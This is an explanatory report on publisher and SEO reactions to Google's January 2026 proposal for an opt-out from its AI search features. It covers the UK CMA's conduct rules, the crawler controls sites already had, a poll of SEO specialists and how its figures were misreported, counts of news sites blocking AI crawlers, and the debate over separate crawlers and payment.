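# Publisher and SEO reactions to Google's January 2026 plan for an AI search opt-out

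## What Google and the UK regulator put forward in January 2026

On 28 January 2026, Google announced that it was exploring a way for websites to keep their content out of the AI-written answers in its search engine while staying in the ordinary results. The same day, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) proposed requiring Google to offer such a choice. Publishers welcomed the plan but called it too weak. Specialists in search engine optimisation (SEO), the work of making pages rank well in search, disagreed about whether sites should use the control at all. Both groups were arguing about the same trade-off, in which a site that leaves the AI answers gives up any visitors those answers send and hopes to win back people who would otherwise have read the answer and stopped there.

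AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that Google shows with search results, linking to some of the pages they draw on. AI Mode is Google's conversational search, which gives longer AI-written answers with links. Google also puts AI summaries in Discover, its personalised feed of articles on mobile devices and a large source of visits for many news sites. The term "AI features" covers all three.

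News publishers depend heavily on Google for traffic. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), the consultation paper that contains the proposed rule, reports that Google Search and Discover accounted for 37% of online referrals in data supplied by a set of news and press publishers, more than all their other third-party sources combined.

### How a page reaches an AI Overview

A crawler is a program that fetches web pages so that a company can index them or use them in other ways. Google's main crawler, Googlebot, fetches pages, and Google stores what it finds there in an index. When somebody types a query, Google retrieves the pages in the index that seem to match and ranks them. These first steps are the same for AI Overviews and for the list of blue links.

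In the extra step, called grounding, Google passes material from the retrieved pages to a language model at the time of the query, and the model writes its answer from that material. Google told the CMA that it trains the models behind AI Overviews and AI Mode to stay close to the links that the query returns and their snippets, the short descriptions under each link. Google said that if a publisher withdrew from grounding, these features could no longer produce accurate, current and cited answers from that publisher's pages.

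Training happens earlier, when a developer runs a model over a vast body of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts that text well. The trained model retains mostly statistical patterns, with no reliable record of which page supplied what. A model that finished training last year cannot include an article published this morning, but grounding can draw on the article as soon as Google has indexed it. Between the two comes fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model for a particular job. The difference between training and grounding matters to site owners because a site that withdraws only from training can still appear in AI Overviews, for which Google fetches pages afresh from its index.

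Google used this distinction with the regulator. It accepted that an opt-out from grounding was technically feasible, but argued that an opt-out from fine-tuning would be counterproductive. The same fine-tuned models help to interpret queries and rank results, so a site that withdrew from them might be ranked wrongly in ordinary search. Separating "generative" and "ranking" models would probably force Google to maintain duplicates. The argument suited Google, but it is hard to dispute that if the answers follow the retrieved text closely, then grounding is where a publisher's work gets used. In January the CMA went along with Google, and its draft covered only grounding within search. After the consultation, the CMA added fine-tuning to the final rule.

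### The controls sites already had

Googlebot collects pages for Google's ordinary search listings, its AI features, its Gemini chatbot and the development of the underlying models. A site could not allow Googlebot for one of these purposes and block it for another. Sites had only partial controls, which Google had added over the years for different reasons.

The bluntest control is robots.txt, a text file in a site's root directory that lists which crawlers may fetch which parts of the site. Blocking Googlebot there keeps the text of a site's pages out of both AI Overviews and ordinary search. The CMA concluded that, given Google's hold on the market, publishers have "no realistic option" but to let the crawler in. The noindex instruction, which sits in the code of a single page, has a similar effect. Googlebot may visit the page, but Google keeps it out of the index, so it appears in neither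 the search listings nor the AI answers.

Only nosnippet came close to doing what publishers wanted. It is also an instruction in a page's code, and Google confirmed to the CMA that it neither shows pages with this instruction in AI Overviews nor uses them to write the summaries. The page keeps its link in the ordinary results but loses its snippet, the lines of text that help a searcher decide whether to click. A variant called data-nosnippet hides marked parts of a page in the same way. Tobitt (2026) reported in *Google ‘exploring updates’ to let publishers opt out of AI Overviews*, an article for the trade publication Press Gazette, that these were the two tools Google recommended to publishers who wanted to stay out of AI Overviews.

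The CMA cited research by Google in which a stripped-down listing, broadly like the one nosnippet produces, cut traffic to publishers by 45%. Google published the figure in February 2019, in a blog post calling for changes to the EU's copyright directive, when it had a strong incentive to show that snippets were good for publishers. The research also predates AI features in search, so it doesn't measure how much traffic a bare link loses when it sits below an AI Overview. Still, the figure is Google's own, and even half that loss would deter most commercial sites from using nosnippet. The CMA added that nosnippet was likely to affect a page's ranking too.

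A site can set Google-Extended in robots.txt to keep its content from training future Gemini models and from grounding answers in the Gemini apps and in Vertex AI, Google's platform for developers. Google says it does not use the setting as a ranking signal, so a site can use it without harm in search. But the setting does not affect AI Overviews or AI Mode, as the trade site Search Engine Roundtable noted in *Google Exploring Ways To Allow Sites To Opt Out Of AI Overviews* (2026). A publisher who used it expecting to leave Google's AI altogether would still have appeared in AI Overviews. Several publishers also told the CMA that they could not work out which services outside search the setting covered.

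So every control that took a page out of AI Overviews also damaged its ordinary listing, and the one control that didn't harm the listing had no effect on AI Overviews. According to the CMA, AI Overviews appear on only a minority of queries, but a page with nosnippet shows as a bare link in every search where it appears, including those without an AI Overview.

The relief was probably real, because Google had run a randomised experiment on queries that trigger an AI Overview, and clicks to publishers' sites fell when the summary appeared. The CMA withheld the size of the fall from its published paper, although it is one of the figures site owners would most want.

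### What gives the CMA power over Google

The *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* lets the CMA write rules for an individual company, but only after designating it as having "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity. To qualify, according to the CMA's *How the UK’s digital markets competition regime works*, a company must have turnover above £1 billion in the UK or £25 billion worldwide, substantial and entrenched market power, and a position of strategic significance. A designation lasts five years.

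The CMA designated Google in general search and search advertising on 10 October 2025, after a nine-month investigation. The introduction to its January consultation, *Google's general search services* (2026), reports that Google has held more than 90% of UK supply among traditional search engines for at least 15 years, and that more than 200,000 UK firms spent over £10 billion on its search advertising in a year. The CMA thought AI assistants might become serious rivals, but that Google's position was likely to last at least another five years. Designation does not imply that Google broke any law. It covers AI Overviews and AI Mode as parts of search, but not the Gemini assistant.

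Once a firm has this status, the CMA can impose conduct requirements, which are binding rules for how the firm behaves in the designated activity. Each requirement must be proportionate and serve fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency, and the CMA must consult the public before imposing it. For the publisher rule, the CMA relied partly on its power to stop a firm from requiring or encouraging people to use one of its products alongside another. This matches the publishers' complaint that a site had to supply Google's AI answers in order to appear in Google Search.

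If Google breaches a conduct requirement without reasonable excuse, the CMA can fine it up to 10% of its corporate group's worldwide turnover. Under the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, the requirement is also a duty owed to anyone a breach may affect. A publisher that loses money through a breach can therefore sue for damages or an injunction without waiting for the CMA to act.

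### The January proposals

The CMA consulted on four draft rules from 28 January to 25 February 2026. One concerned publishers. The others covered fair ranking of search results, screens where people choose their search engine, and users' right to move their search data elsewhere.

"Publisher" has a very wide meaning in the draft. It takes in any party that makes web content available to people in the UK who use Google's search services, which means shops, hobby sites and foreign companies as much as newspapers. For all of them, Google would have to:

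- provide a control that withholds content from grounding in search AI features, for a whole site, a directory or a single page;
- refrain from ranking signals whose purpose is to push opted-out content down, and keep its ordinary listing unchanged, snippet included;
- respect the choice in substance, without acquiring the same content from another source;
- give each publisher separate figures for its content in AI features, covering impressions (showings of a link), clicks, and click-through rate (clicks divided by impressions);
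- take reasonable steps to attribute content accurately, with a clear way for readers to reach any page that contributed significantly to an answer.

Outside search, the CMA expected Google to clarify Google-Extended and widen it to cover the training of generative models and grounding in services such as the Gemini assistant. It also wanted Google to define both controls by what a service does rather than by product name, so that they would cover new AI features from release.

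The page-level option came from publishers. A few had told the CMA that they wanted to treat different kinds of content differently. A news site might leave its archive in AI Overviews but remove a premium investigation, or a story that could become libellous if summarised badly. Page-level control would cost Google more to build, because robots.txt suits directories better than single pages. The CMA reasoned that the cost must be manageable because nosnippet already worked page by page.

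The draft's protection against ranking penalties is weaker than it first looks. It forbids only signals whose purpose is to demote sites that opt out, and the CMA conceded in its notes that Google may be unable to control every second-order effect of the opt-out on its ranking system. Suppose a site opts out and drops from third place to sixth a month later. Its owner would have trouble showing whether the opt-out caused the drop or whether Google intended it. A companion rule on fair ranking was meant to help through better explanations and a stronger complaints process, but sites would still have to notice the problem themselves.

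The ban on getting round an opt-out also has an exception. Google could not pay a third party to crawl an opted-out site, which Tobitt noted other AI platforms are believed to have done. But the CMA thought it reasonable for Google to take the same content from open-source datasets, provided that whoever compiled them had obtained it legally. This is a real gap, because copies of news articles spread widely on the web. It probably matters more for training than for grounding, since an old dataset is little use for answering questions about today's news.

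The data requirement responded to publishers' complaint that they lacked data, which made it difficult to decide rationally whether to opt out. Search Console, Google's free tool for showing site owners their search data, combined clicks and impressions from AI features with all others. Google did not tell publishers how often their content appeared in AI Overviews, and its terms of service barred them from scraping the results to find out. Google was saying publicly that AI Overviews sent higher-quality visitors, who were more likely, for example, to take out a subscription, but publishers told the CMA that they had no way to check. The draft therefore called for information on the quality of clicks as well as their number. It did not require Google to report AI Overviews and AI Mode separately, although several publishers had asked for that. Google objected that individual features change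 too quickly, and the CMA provisionally agreed that one combined figure would be enough.

The proposed attribution rule was softer, letting Google weigh clear links against design, user experience and variety of sources. The CMA expected the opt-out itself to help, because Google would have a reason to treat sites well if they could leave. That incentive would be strong only if many sites were willing to leave, and in January nobody knew how many were.

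The proposals did not include payment for publishers. In *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026), a blog post published with the consultation, the CMA said it would watch the effect of these first measures for 12 months before deciding whether to act on fair and reasonable terms for publishers' content. It said publishers need a choice over how their content is used before they can bargain, and admitted that the rule would not solve all their problems.

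### Google's statement of 28 January

Google's five-paragraph reply, *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features*, begins with the tools the company already provided, from robots.txt to Google-Extended, and presents the next step as a continuation of them. In the sentence that made the headlines, Google says it is "now exploring updates to our controls" so that sites can specifically opt out of generative AI features in Search.

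Google said only that it was "exploring" the control, and gave no date or design. It did not say whether the control would work by page or only by site, whether it would be available outside the UK, or how using it would affect a site's ranking. It also did not mention separate data. Google had already told the CMA that an opt-out from grounding was technically feasible, so engineering doubts are unlikely to explain all of its caution. More likely, it did not want to commit to a design while the regulator was still consulting on one.

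The statement attaches two conditions. New controls must not break Search in a way that leaves people with a "fragmented or confusing experience", and they must be "simple and scalable" for website owners. Both conditions could matter in a negotiation, though they sound harmless. An AI Overview with fewer sources is, in a sense, fragmented, and that becomes more likely as more sites opt out, so the first condition, read strictly, is an objection to any widely used opt-out. The second can support a single site-wide switch at least as easily as the page-by-page choice that the CMA had in mind.

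Search Engine Roundtable welcomed the prospect of more control for site owners, but was a little impatient. It said Google had already thought of ways to do this and had chosen the least helpful one.

### Timeline to December 2026

- 1 January 2025: The UK's digital markets competition regime comes into force.
- 14 January 2025: The CMA's *Google's general search and search advertising services* case opens with an investigation into Google's market status.
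- 24 June 2025: The CMA proposes to designate Google and publishes a roadmap of possible measures.
- 10 October 2025: The CMA confirms that Google has strategic market status in search.
- 28 January 2026: The CMA opens its consultation, and Google says it is exploring an opt-out.
- 25 February 2026: The consultation closes.
- 18 March 2026: The CMA publishes the responses, and Google (2026) sets out its own position in public.
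- 3 June 2026: The CMA imposes the publisher rule and gives Google nine months to implement all of it.
- 17 June 2026: The CMA imposes the rules on fair ranking and data portability.
- June 2026: Google begins testing an opt-out control in Search Console.
- 1 December 2026: Google releases click data for its AI features.

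## The poll in which a third said they would block Google

The first attempt to find out how many sites would leave Google's AI features came within hours of Google's announcement. Barry Schwartz runs Search Engine Roundtable and is a contributing editor at Search Engine Land, another trade site. On 28 January 2026 he asked on X: "Would you block Google from using your content for AI Overviews and AI Mode?" At the foot of its news item on the announcement, Search Engine Roundtable invited readers who were on X to vote. By the next morning Schwartz had just over 350 responses, and he reported them twice, in Search Engine Roundtable's *Poll* (2026) and, for Search Engine Land, in *1/3rd of publishers say they will block Google Search AI-generative features*:

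- "Yes, I'd block Google": 33.2%
- "No, I wouldn't block": 41.9%
- "I am not sure yet": 24.9%

In heads, that is roughly 116 people for blocking, 147 against and 87 undecided.

### How writers reported the result

Schwartz wrote in his Search Engine Roundtable headline that 33% "will block" Google's AI search, although he had asked what people would do with a control that did not yet exist. In its daily recap, the site told readers that "only 33% of you" would block, which makes a third sound small. Search Engine Land treated the 33% as the news and attributed it to "publishers".

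The word "publishers" is the most misleading part of the headline. Schwartz wrote in his opening paragraph that he had polled "the SEO community on X", which includes consultants, agency staff and people who work for shops or software firms, as well as some who work for newspapers. The headline is defensible under the CMA's definition of a publisher, which is so wide that nearly all of their sites would qualify. But many readers would have taken "publishers" to mean the news companies that had been pressing for an opt-out, and the poll can't show what those companies thought. SEO specialists also often advise on a decision like this but lack the authority to make it.

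Schwartz also wrote that "most" respondents would not opt out. They were the largest group but not a majority, since 58% of respondents either would block Google or had not decided. He seems to use "most" loosely. Search Engine Roundtable's *Poll* (2025), about an earlier survey, said in its headline that most SEOs were scared about AI Mode, but 45% had chosen the frightened answer.

Descriptions of the poll became less accurate still as other people repeated its results. In June 2026, three days after Google began testing its opt-out control, Digital Applied's marketing guide *GSC AI Reports* (2026) reported the January figures as 41.9% of SEOs "choosing to stay in" and 33.2% "opting out". Respondents had made neither choice, because the control was not yet available in January. The support site techhelp.ca described the respondents correctly in its text but presented the same three percentages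 in a chart as publisher opinions.

### What 350 responses can show

A quarter of the respondents were undecided. Among the rest, about 44% said they would block Google (33.2 divided by 75.1), a much closer split than "only 33%" suggests. If all the undecided respondents had chosen a side, about two thirds of them would have had to choose blocking for the two sides to be equal.

If the 350 respondents were a random sample of everyone who works in SEO, the usual 95% margin of error on the 33.2% who said they would block Google would be 1.96 × √(0.332 × 0.668 / 350) = 0.049, or about 5 percentage points. The true share would then probably lie between 28% and 38%.

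"No" led "yes" by 8.7 points. This lead needs its own margin of error because both shares come from the same people, and a voter who switches sides moves the gap by two votes. The formula is 1.96 × √((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²)/n), which gives about 9.0 points. The lead falls just inside that margin, so even a perfectly random sample of this size could not rule out a tie. With about 380 responses and the same percentages, the lead would have exceeded the margin.

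These margins understate the poll's uncertainty because they assume a random sample, which this was not. The respondents were people who saw Schwartz's post or his news item, had an account on X, and cared enough to vote. If people who wanted to stay in Google's AI answers were about a quarter more likely to vote than people who wanted to leave, an evenly split community would have produced Schwartz's result. Nobody knows whether the bias ran that way. Followers of a search news site tend to earn their living from being visible on Google, which might have raised the "no" vote, but anger at Google might have brought out more "yes" voters.

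Collecting 35,000 responses in the same way would have shrunk the calculated margin of error on the 33.2% to half a point, but it would not have reduced the bias.

The May 2025 survey suggests that a poll's results can depend on who posts it. Joe Youngblood asked people on X how they felt about AI Mode replacing search, and 45% of 276 voters said they were "scared out of my mind". Another SEO specialist later posted a poll whose results looked "pretty different", according to an update from Search Engine Roundtable. The two polls may have differed in wording as well as in audience, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

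Another poll, however, hints that the choice of platform matters little. In May 2026 Schwartz asked on LinkedIn and X whether AI Mode would replace Google Search, and received more than 1,000 votes in total. Search Engine Roundtable's *66% Of SEOs Say AI Mode Won't Replace Google Search* (2026) reports that 66% said no on LinkedIn and 68.9% on X, though Schwartz was drawing on his own audience both times.

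Each respondent also had one vote, so a consultant with forty clients would have counted the same as a hobbyist with one blog or the head of search at a national newspaper. Even a flawless poll of SEO specialists would therefore not show what share of sites would block Google, and still less what share of its source material Google would lose.

### What the respondents did not know

People voted within about a day of Google's announcement, before there was any design to judge. Schwartz's answer to how sites would opt out was "We don't know." He expected the mechanism to matter a great deal, because more sites would be tempted to opt out if it were easy.

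Schwartz did not specify in the question whether a site that blocked the AI features would keep its place in ordinary search, and the tools available in January gave people good reason to fear that it would not. Someone who voted "no" may have been rejecting a possible loss of ranking rather than the opt-out itself. The question also omitted Discover, and it combined AI Overviews with AI Mode, so a respondent who wanted to block only one of those two had no suitable answer.

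Google clarified some of this in June in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*. A single switch covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI Overviews in Discover, and a site that uses it receives no traffic or impressions from any of them. Google also promised not to use the switch as a ranking signal. Any January voters who had guessed that each feature would have its own switch, or that opting out would hurt their rankings, were therefore voting on a different control from the one Google described.

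The biggest gap was in traffic data, because respondents were deciding whether to give up visitors they had never been able to count. Publishers still lacked that data when the control appeared. In Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use*, Stuart Forrest, a former audience development director at Bauer Media Group, complained that without click data publishers could not tell whether AI Overviews sent them readers or kept readers away.

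Schwartz wished his poll had drawn more responses, and he thought that "most people do not know yet". But only a quarter of respondents said they were unsure. He may have meant that many of the firm answers were guesses, which seems a fair reading given how little information anyone had. He added that no one would know how many sites would opt out until the mechanism was released, and he advised site owners to test it then and compare the results of staying in and opting out.

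### The 79% of news sites that blocked AI crawlers

As an example of the counts he expected to see, Schwartz quoted a figure from the week before: 79% of almost 100 top news websites in the UK and US were blocking at least one crawler used for AI training. That figure counts sites already blocking a training crawler, while his 33% is the share of poll respondents who said they would block Google, so the gap between the two doesn't measure how news publishers differ from everybody else.

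Schwartz took the 79% figure from Tobitt (2026), *Eight in ten of world’s biggest news websites now block AI training*, published in Press Gazette on 22 January. The figure originated in *Which News Sites Block AI Crawlers in 2025?*, a study by BuzzStream, which sells software for digital PR. BuzzStream took the 50 news sites with the most traffic in each country, removed duplicates, and checked each site's robots.txt file for instructions to 11 AI crawlers. It classed six of these as training crawlers, four as retrieval crawlers, which fetch pages while a chatbot is answering a user, and one as an indexing crawler. A site counted towards the 79% if its file disallowed at least one training crawler.

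Many of the sites that blocked at least one training crawler did not block Google-Extended, the only setting on the list that concerned Google. It was the least blocked, at 46%, even though blocking it would not have hurt a site's ranking. The most blocked, at 75%, was the crawler of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that keeps a free archive of the web. Among the American sites, 58% blocked Google-Extended, compared with 29% of the British ones, which is striking given that the CMA was writing its rule for the UK.

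Large news sites are also unusual. The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, reads the robots.txt files of about 500 publishers and reports much lower blocking rates in *AI preferences and opt-out signals*. About half of those publishers block no AI crawlers.

| Crawler or setting | Main use | Blocked in BuzzStream's sample | Blocked in IPTC's sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCBot (Common Crawl) | Training | 75% | 41.3% |
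| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Training | 69% | 37.5% |
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | Training | 62% | 38.1% |
| Google-Extended | Training | 46% | 29.9% |
| OAI-SearchBot (OpenAI) | Retrieval | 49% | 20.0% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | Retrieval | 40% | 24.8% |

BuzzStream's totals need some caution. It reported that 14% of the sites it studied blocked every crawler on the list, but Tobitt, using the same analysis, named 17 domains among the top 50 that did so. Seventeen out of at most 100 is at least 17%, so the two counts cannot both be right if they use the same definition. The discrepancy is too small to matter much for the 79% figure.

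The number of news sites blocking AI crawlers had been growing for years. The Reuters Institute's *How many news websites block AI crawlers* found that at the end of 2023, 48% of top news sites across ten countries were blocking OpenAI's crawlers and 24% were blocking Google's. In February 2024, Press Gazette found that 61 of the 106 biggest UK and US news sites (58%) blocked at least one AI crawler.

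Blocking these 11 crawlers does not remove a site from Google's AI answers. Those depend on Googlebot, which BuzzStream did not include in its analysis. The BBC, the New York Times and the Daily Mail were among the sites that blocked all 11, but Google could still use their pages in AI Overviews unless they had also applied a tool such as nosnippet.

A newspaper also loses very little by blocking an AI bot such as GPTBot. Harry Clarkson-Bennett, SEO director at the Telegraph, told BuzzStream that publishers block these bots because there is "almost no value exchange", as chatbots are not built to send readers and the companies behind them won't pay. But a newspaper that leaves AI Overviews gives up its links in a prominent part of the search page that supplies much of its audience. Clarkson-Bennett suspected that publishers were more lenient with Google because they got more from it. If so,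 the 79% figure is a poor guide to how many publishers would use the new control.

BuzzStream found that 71% of the sites blocked at least one retrieval crawler. This figure makes a better comparison, because blocking a retrieval crawler does keep a site out of live AI answers. But those answers came from ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, not from Google, which the sites depended on most for visitors.

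### Later polls and counts

Schwartz predicted "many reports on how many sites are opting out". As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published one, and no later poll seems to have repeated his question.

Part of the reason is probably that the new control sits inside Search Console, where only the site's owner and Google can see it. Anyone can open a site's robots.txt file, which is how BuzzStream and the IPTC could count blocked crawlers. An outsider might notice that a newspaper had vanished from AI Overviews, but that wouldn't prove it had opted out, because Google leaves sites out of individual answers for many reasons. The older nosnippet instruction is visible in a page's code, but the IPTC keeps it apart from its main opt-out figures because publishers may have added it for reasons unrelated to AI.

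The European Commission has come closest to a proper survey. It sent publishers a questionnaire in July 2026, with answers due by 28 August, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*, reported from a Reuters story. The Commission asked whether they planned to use the opt-out and what would persuade them to. It was gathering evidence for an antitrust investigation into Google's use of online content for AI, which it had opened in December 2025. The answers do not appear to be public. They would also be early ones, since Google finished rolling out the control only on 31 August, according to Dunn, in *Are Publishers Actually Opting Out of Google's AI Search?*

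The limited trade press coverage suggests slow uptake among news publishers. At a Press Gazette event around the start of July, Eugene Huang of Prorata, a company that offers publishers a share of revenue from AI answers, told them it would be a "travesty" if none of them opted out. Tobitt (2026), in *‘Travesty’ if publishers don’t take up chance to opt out*, gave no figure for how many had done so. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out*, reported that in November some publishers were still waiting for click data before they would test the control.

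Publishers could value the control even if few used it. When the CMA imposed its rule in June, VideoWeek (2026) wrote that publishers mainly wanted the option so they could bargain over access to their content, and that the rule would not necessarily lead many to opt out. A publisher with that aim could truthfully have answered "no" to Schwartz's question and still have wanted Google to build the control.

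## Why publishers asked for separate crawlers and payment

Publishers who wanted an opt-out mainly for bargaining needed one that Google would respect and that they could afford to use. Many doubted that the January proposals would ensure either. Digiday's *Google's forced AI opt out* collected early objections from trade bodies and campaigners, who welcomed the plan but wanted separate crawlers, payment, and proof that Google was honouring opt-outs. Several of them then made written submissions to the CMA, and Google submitted 58 pages.

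### One crawler or two

Competition authorities distinguish between behavioural remedies, which tell a company how to act, and structural ones, which change how the company or its systems are organised. The CMA proposed a behavioural remedy. Googlebot would still fetch each page for every purpose, and Google would promise to keep the uses separate afterwards. Google would have to leave a page out of AI Overviews if its owner had opted out, but the owner could not observe whether it did so.

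With separate crawlers, Google would use one program to collect pages for search and another to collect them for AI. A site could then allow the search crawler and block the AI crawler, either in robots.txt or at the server. The server's logs would show which crawler had fetched each page.

Owen Meredith, chief executive of the British newspaper trade body the News Media Association, told Digiday that separate crawlers were the "cleanest solution". He said he was sceptical of a remedy in which Google sorts the data after scraping it. He wanted more than two crawlers, and Tobitt quoted him asking for "full physical separation of crawlers for Search and individual AI products". In a letter to a House of Lords committee, he also said that Google should need a publisher's informed consent before crawling its site for AI search.

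Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that sells advertising for independent websites, told Digiday that Google could separate its crawlers "by tomorrow" if it wanted to. He thought Google kept a single crawler because it gives the company an advantage over OpenAI and others. Google does have this advantage, because many news sites block OpenAI's crawlers but can't realistically block Googlebot. But a working opt-out would also remove much of the advantage, so this argument supports giving publishers a choice more than it supports separate crawlers.

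Digiday also reported that Google drew up a plan in 2024 to separate its crawler, then dropped it. Foxglove, a technology campaign non-profit that complained to the CMA about AI Overviews in 2025, said the same. Neither identified the document containing the plan. The CMA's *Consultation* (2026) cites an internal Google document of 12 April 2024 called "Search (including SGE) Publisher Controls" (SGE was the early name for AI Overviews). The CMA took it as evidence that Google had been considering finer controls since at least that date. If this is the plan Bannister's side meant, Google had long considered giving publishers more choice, but the document's title refers to controls and doesn't mention crawlers.

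Jason Kint, who runs the American trade body Digital Content Next, wanted the separation of Google's crawlers, and of the data each one collects, to stay "firmly on the table". His reason was a pattern he saw in Google's antitrust defeats around the world, in which the company used data from one monopoly to build another. Separation would restrict Google even where no publisher had objected, which goes well beyond the problem the CMA was trying to solve.

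The CMA lists ten respondents who thought its controls a poor substitute for separate crawlers, including the BBC, the Guardian's owner, the Daily Mail's owner and the network company Cloudflare. The News Media Association is not on the list, and its written response was milder than its chief executive, Meredith, had been in the press. It recognised the CMA's "proportionality constraints" and asked for separate crawlers as a backstop, to follow swiftly if Google did not comply or the controls did not work.

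A group of competition law academics at SCiDA had a similar view. SCiDA is a publicly funded research project at the universities of Exeter and Düsseldorf that compares digital regulation in the UK, the EU and Germany. In *Response to the CMA Consultation on Proposed Conduct Requirements*, Andriychuk, Podszun and colleagues (2026) called the central problem "compelled consent", meaning that publishers had let Google crawl their pages for search and then could not stop it using them for AI. Members of the group attended the CMA's roundtable with publishers in February, where several participants said that separate crawlers were the only effective solution. The academics reported this claim without endorsing it, and broadly supported the CMA's approach. A University of Exeter news item about the response, *Reforms to Google’s web search dominance could address a “fundamental asymmetry”*, wrongly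 presents compelled consent as something the CMA wanted to introduce.

### Why the CMA said no to separate crawlers

The CMA judged that the two remedies would work about equally well, then chose the less burdensome one.

Google estimated the direct cost of separating its crawlers at over £150 million a year, for a second index, new data pipelines and running the extra crawler. Beyond that, it said it would have to retrain its models and take engineers away from other work. Google's *Response to CMA Consultation on Proposed Search Conduct Requirements* (2026) called separation an "extreme structural remedy" that might double the crawling load on sites that wanted to appear in AI features.

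The CMA also made its own rough estimate of what a second crawler would cost website owners and their hosts. OpenAI's crawlers ran at about 30% of Googlebot's scale in July 2025, so the CMA assumed that a separate AI crawler would add 30% to Google's crawling. It took this to mean fetching an extra 30% of Google's index each month. The index holds about 100 million gigabytes, and the CMA assumed a price of $0.12 for each gigabyte that a site sends out:

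100 million GB × 0.30 × 12 months × $0.12 ≈ $43 million a year

The CMA then converted the sum into pounds and averaged it over five years, counting no cost in the first year. The result is about £25 million a year, or £50 million if the amount of data doubles.

Neither the burden on websites nor the cost to Google looks decisive. The burden is tiny for each site, as the CMA acknowledged, and would fall mostly on sites that let both crawlers in. Cloudflare pointed out that a site that blocked the AI crawler might see its load drop. Google estimated its own cost at £150 million, a figure it described as "directional only". That is under 1% of the £20 billion or more that Google earns from UK advertisers each year, according to Press Gazette's analysis.

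Publishers doubted the estimate because Google already runs many crawlers. Foxglove counted nearly 20 besides the main one, and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic use separate crawlers for search and for training. The CMA replied that Google's other crawlers are too small to be a useful comparison. Googlebot made about half of all web crawls in May 2025, while Google's image crawler made 3.3% and its remaining crawlers together made 4.3%. The Association of Online Publishers had cited Microsoft as a company that already separates its crawlers, but Microsoft told the CMA that compulsory separation would be disproportionate.

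Although Google could afford to separate its crawlers, the CMA has to prefer a cheaper remedy if it works as well. The dispute is therefore about whether the two remedies are equally effective.

The CMA had a good argument that separate crawlers would not remove the need to trust Google. Google would own both crawlers, and Googlebot would still collect every page whose owner wanted it in search. Google would therefore have a copy of a page even if its owner had blocked the AI crawler. Only an internal rule would keep that copy out of the AI systems, so somebody would still have to inspect them. Separate crawlers would, however, let owners refuse AI crawling at their own sites, where they could see the refusal.

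A separate crawler would still have given publishers logs that Google did not control. It would also have made it easier for outside companies to enforce refusals or run marketplaces where AI firms pay for access. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in this because it sells websites tools for managing crawlers. *Google's AI advantage*, by Palmieri and Hufnagel of Cloudflare, called separation "the only path to a fair Internet". The CMA accepted that separate crawlers might help such marketplaces but thought that well-made controls would achieve its aim without separation. It also noted that Cloudflare and the European Publishers Council had recognised that good controls could help publishers.

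### Whether an opt-out helps publishers get paid

Any rule on fair payment was at least 12 months away, so publishers had to rely on the opt-out for leverage. When the CMA announced the final rule in June, it said the new tools would put publishers "in a stronger position to negotiate content deals with Google".

A seller's bargaining power depends on what happens if the talks fail. Suppose, using invented figures, that Google's AI features take visits worth £50,000 a year from a news site and send back visits worth £20,000. In January the site could leave those features only by damaging its ordinary listings, which might cost it several hundred thousand pounds, so Google had no reason to take a threat to leave seriously. With a clean opt-out, the site could give up the £20,000 and hope to recover the £50,000. That would leave it £30,000 better off, so Google would have to offer at least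 that much to keep the site's pages in AI answers.

But the site recovers the £50,000 only if the AI summary disappears. Google would more probably write the summary anyway, using a rival's pages, and readers would still go no further than the summary. If the site recovered only £10,000 from returning visitors, leaving would make it £10,000 worse off, so its threat to leave would again not be credible.

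Sajeeda Merali, chief executive of the Professional Publishers Association, which represents about 250 media organisations, told Digiday that the opt-out was "an essential safeguard" but that AI Overviews would still replace clicks in many contexts. Without a clear licensing model, she said, "the commercial imbalance remains". Tim Cowen of the campaign group Movement for an Open Web told Tobitt that by opting out, publishers would only lose the "meagre crumbs of traffic" they got from AI Overviews. He wanted Google to pay for the business they had lost.

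The News Media Association admitted the same weakness, writing that if only a few publishers use the controls, Google can fill its answers with other content and those few will have little leverage. It worried especially about small publishers, who might not know about the controls or have the technical skill to use them, and asked for a simple "Publisher Choice Tool" in Search Console with repeated reminders. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, wanted Google to use only the content of publishers who had opted in, but the CMA kept the opt-out. An opt-in default would have solved the problem of scattered refusals, because Google would have started with no publisher content and had to persuade publishers to join.

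Publishers have more leverage when they have material that nobody else does. Google can't easily replace a newspaper's account of a local trial if no one else covered it, but it can get football results from many sites. This is partly why the association cared so much about page-level controls. A publisher that must choose for its whole site can't protect its most valuable pages without also withdrawing the pages it wants people to discover, and Google knows the publisher will hesitate to do that.

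The association pointed out that publishers have always been free to leave Google Search, and that this never won them fair terms. The comparison is imperfect because leaving search is ruinous, which may not be true of leaving only the AI features. Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen gave the CMA a closer precedent. The EU's 2019 copyright directive gave press publishers the right to refuse use of their content or demand a fee, and they argued that Google's stronger bargaining position had undermined it. They wanted a mandatory licensing scheme.

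Publishers and Google also disagreed about what publishers would be selling. According to Digiday, Google has said that it will never pay for training, which leaves grounding. Many publishers asked for separate controls over training, fine-tuning and grounding, so that they could allow one use and refuse or charge for another. The News Media Association added that publishers often license work from freelancers and agencies on terms that restrict its reuse, so a single permission for every AI use might put them in breach. Google, despite not intending to pay for training, called splitting Google-Extended in this way a "free-rider's charter", arguing that publishers could take the traffic that comes from grounding while refusing the training that makes the products possible. The CMA decided against further separate controls, saying that it had seen no evidence that its aim required them.

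Meredith called the delay on payment "disappointing". His association said a rule on fair terms had already been in the CMA's second tier of priorities before the CMA pushed it back further. It asked for work on the details to start at once, even if enforcement came later. It also said that a control over AI features does not address the value Google gets from news in ordinary search. In its June decision, the CMA said it would bring the work forward "if needed". It plans to watch for deals between Google and publishers as one sign of whether the publishers' bargaining position has improved.

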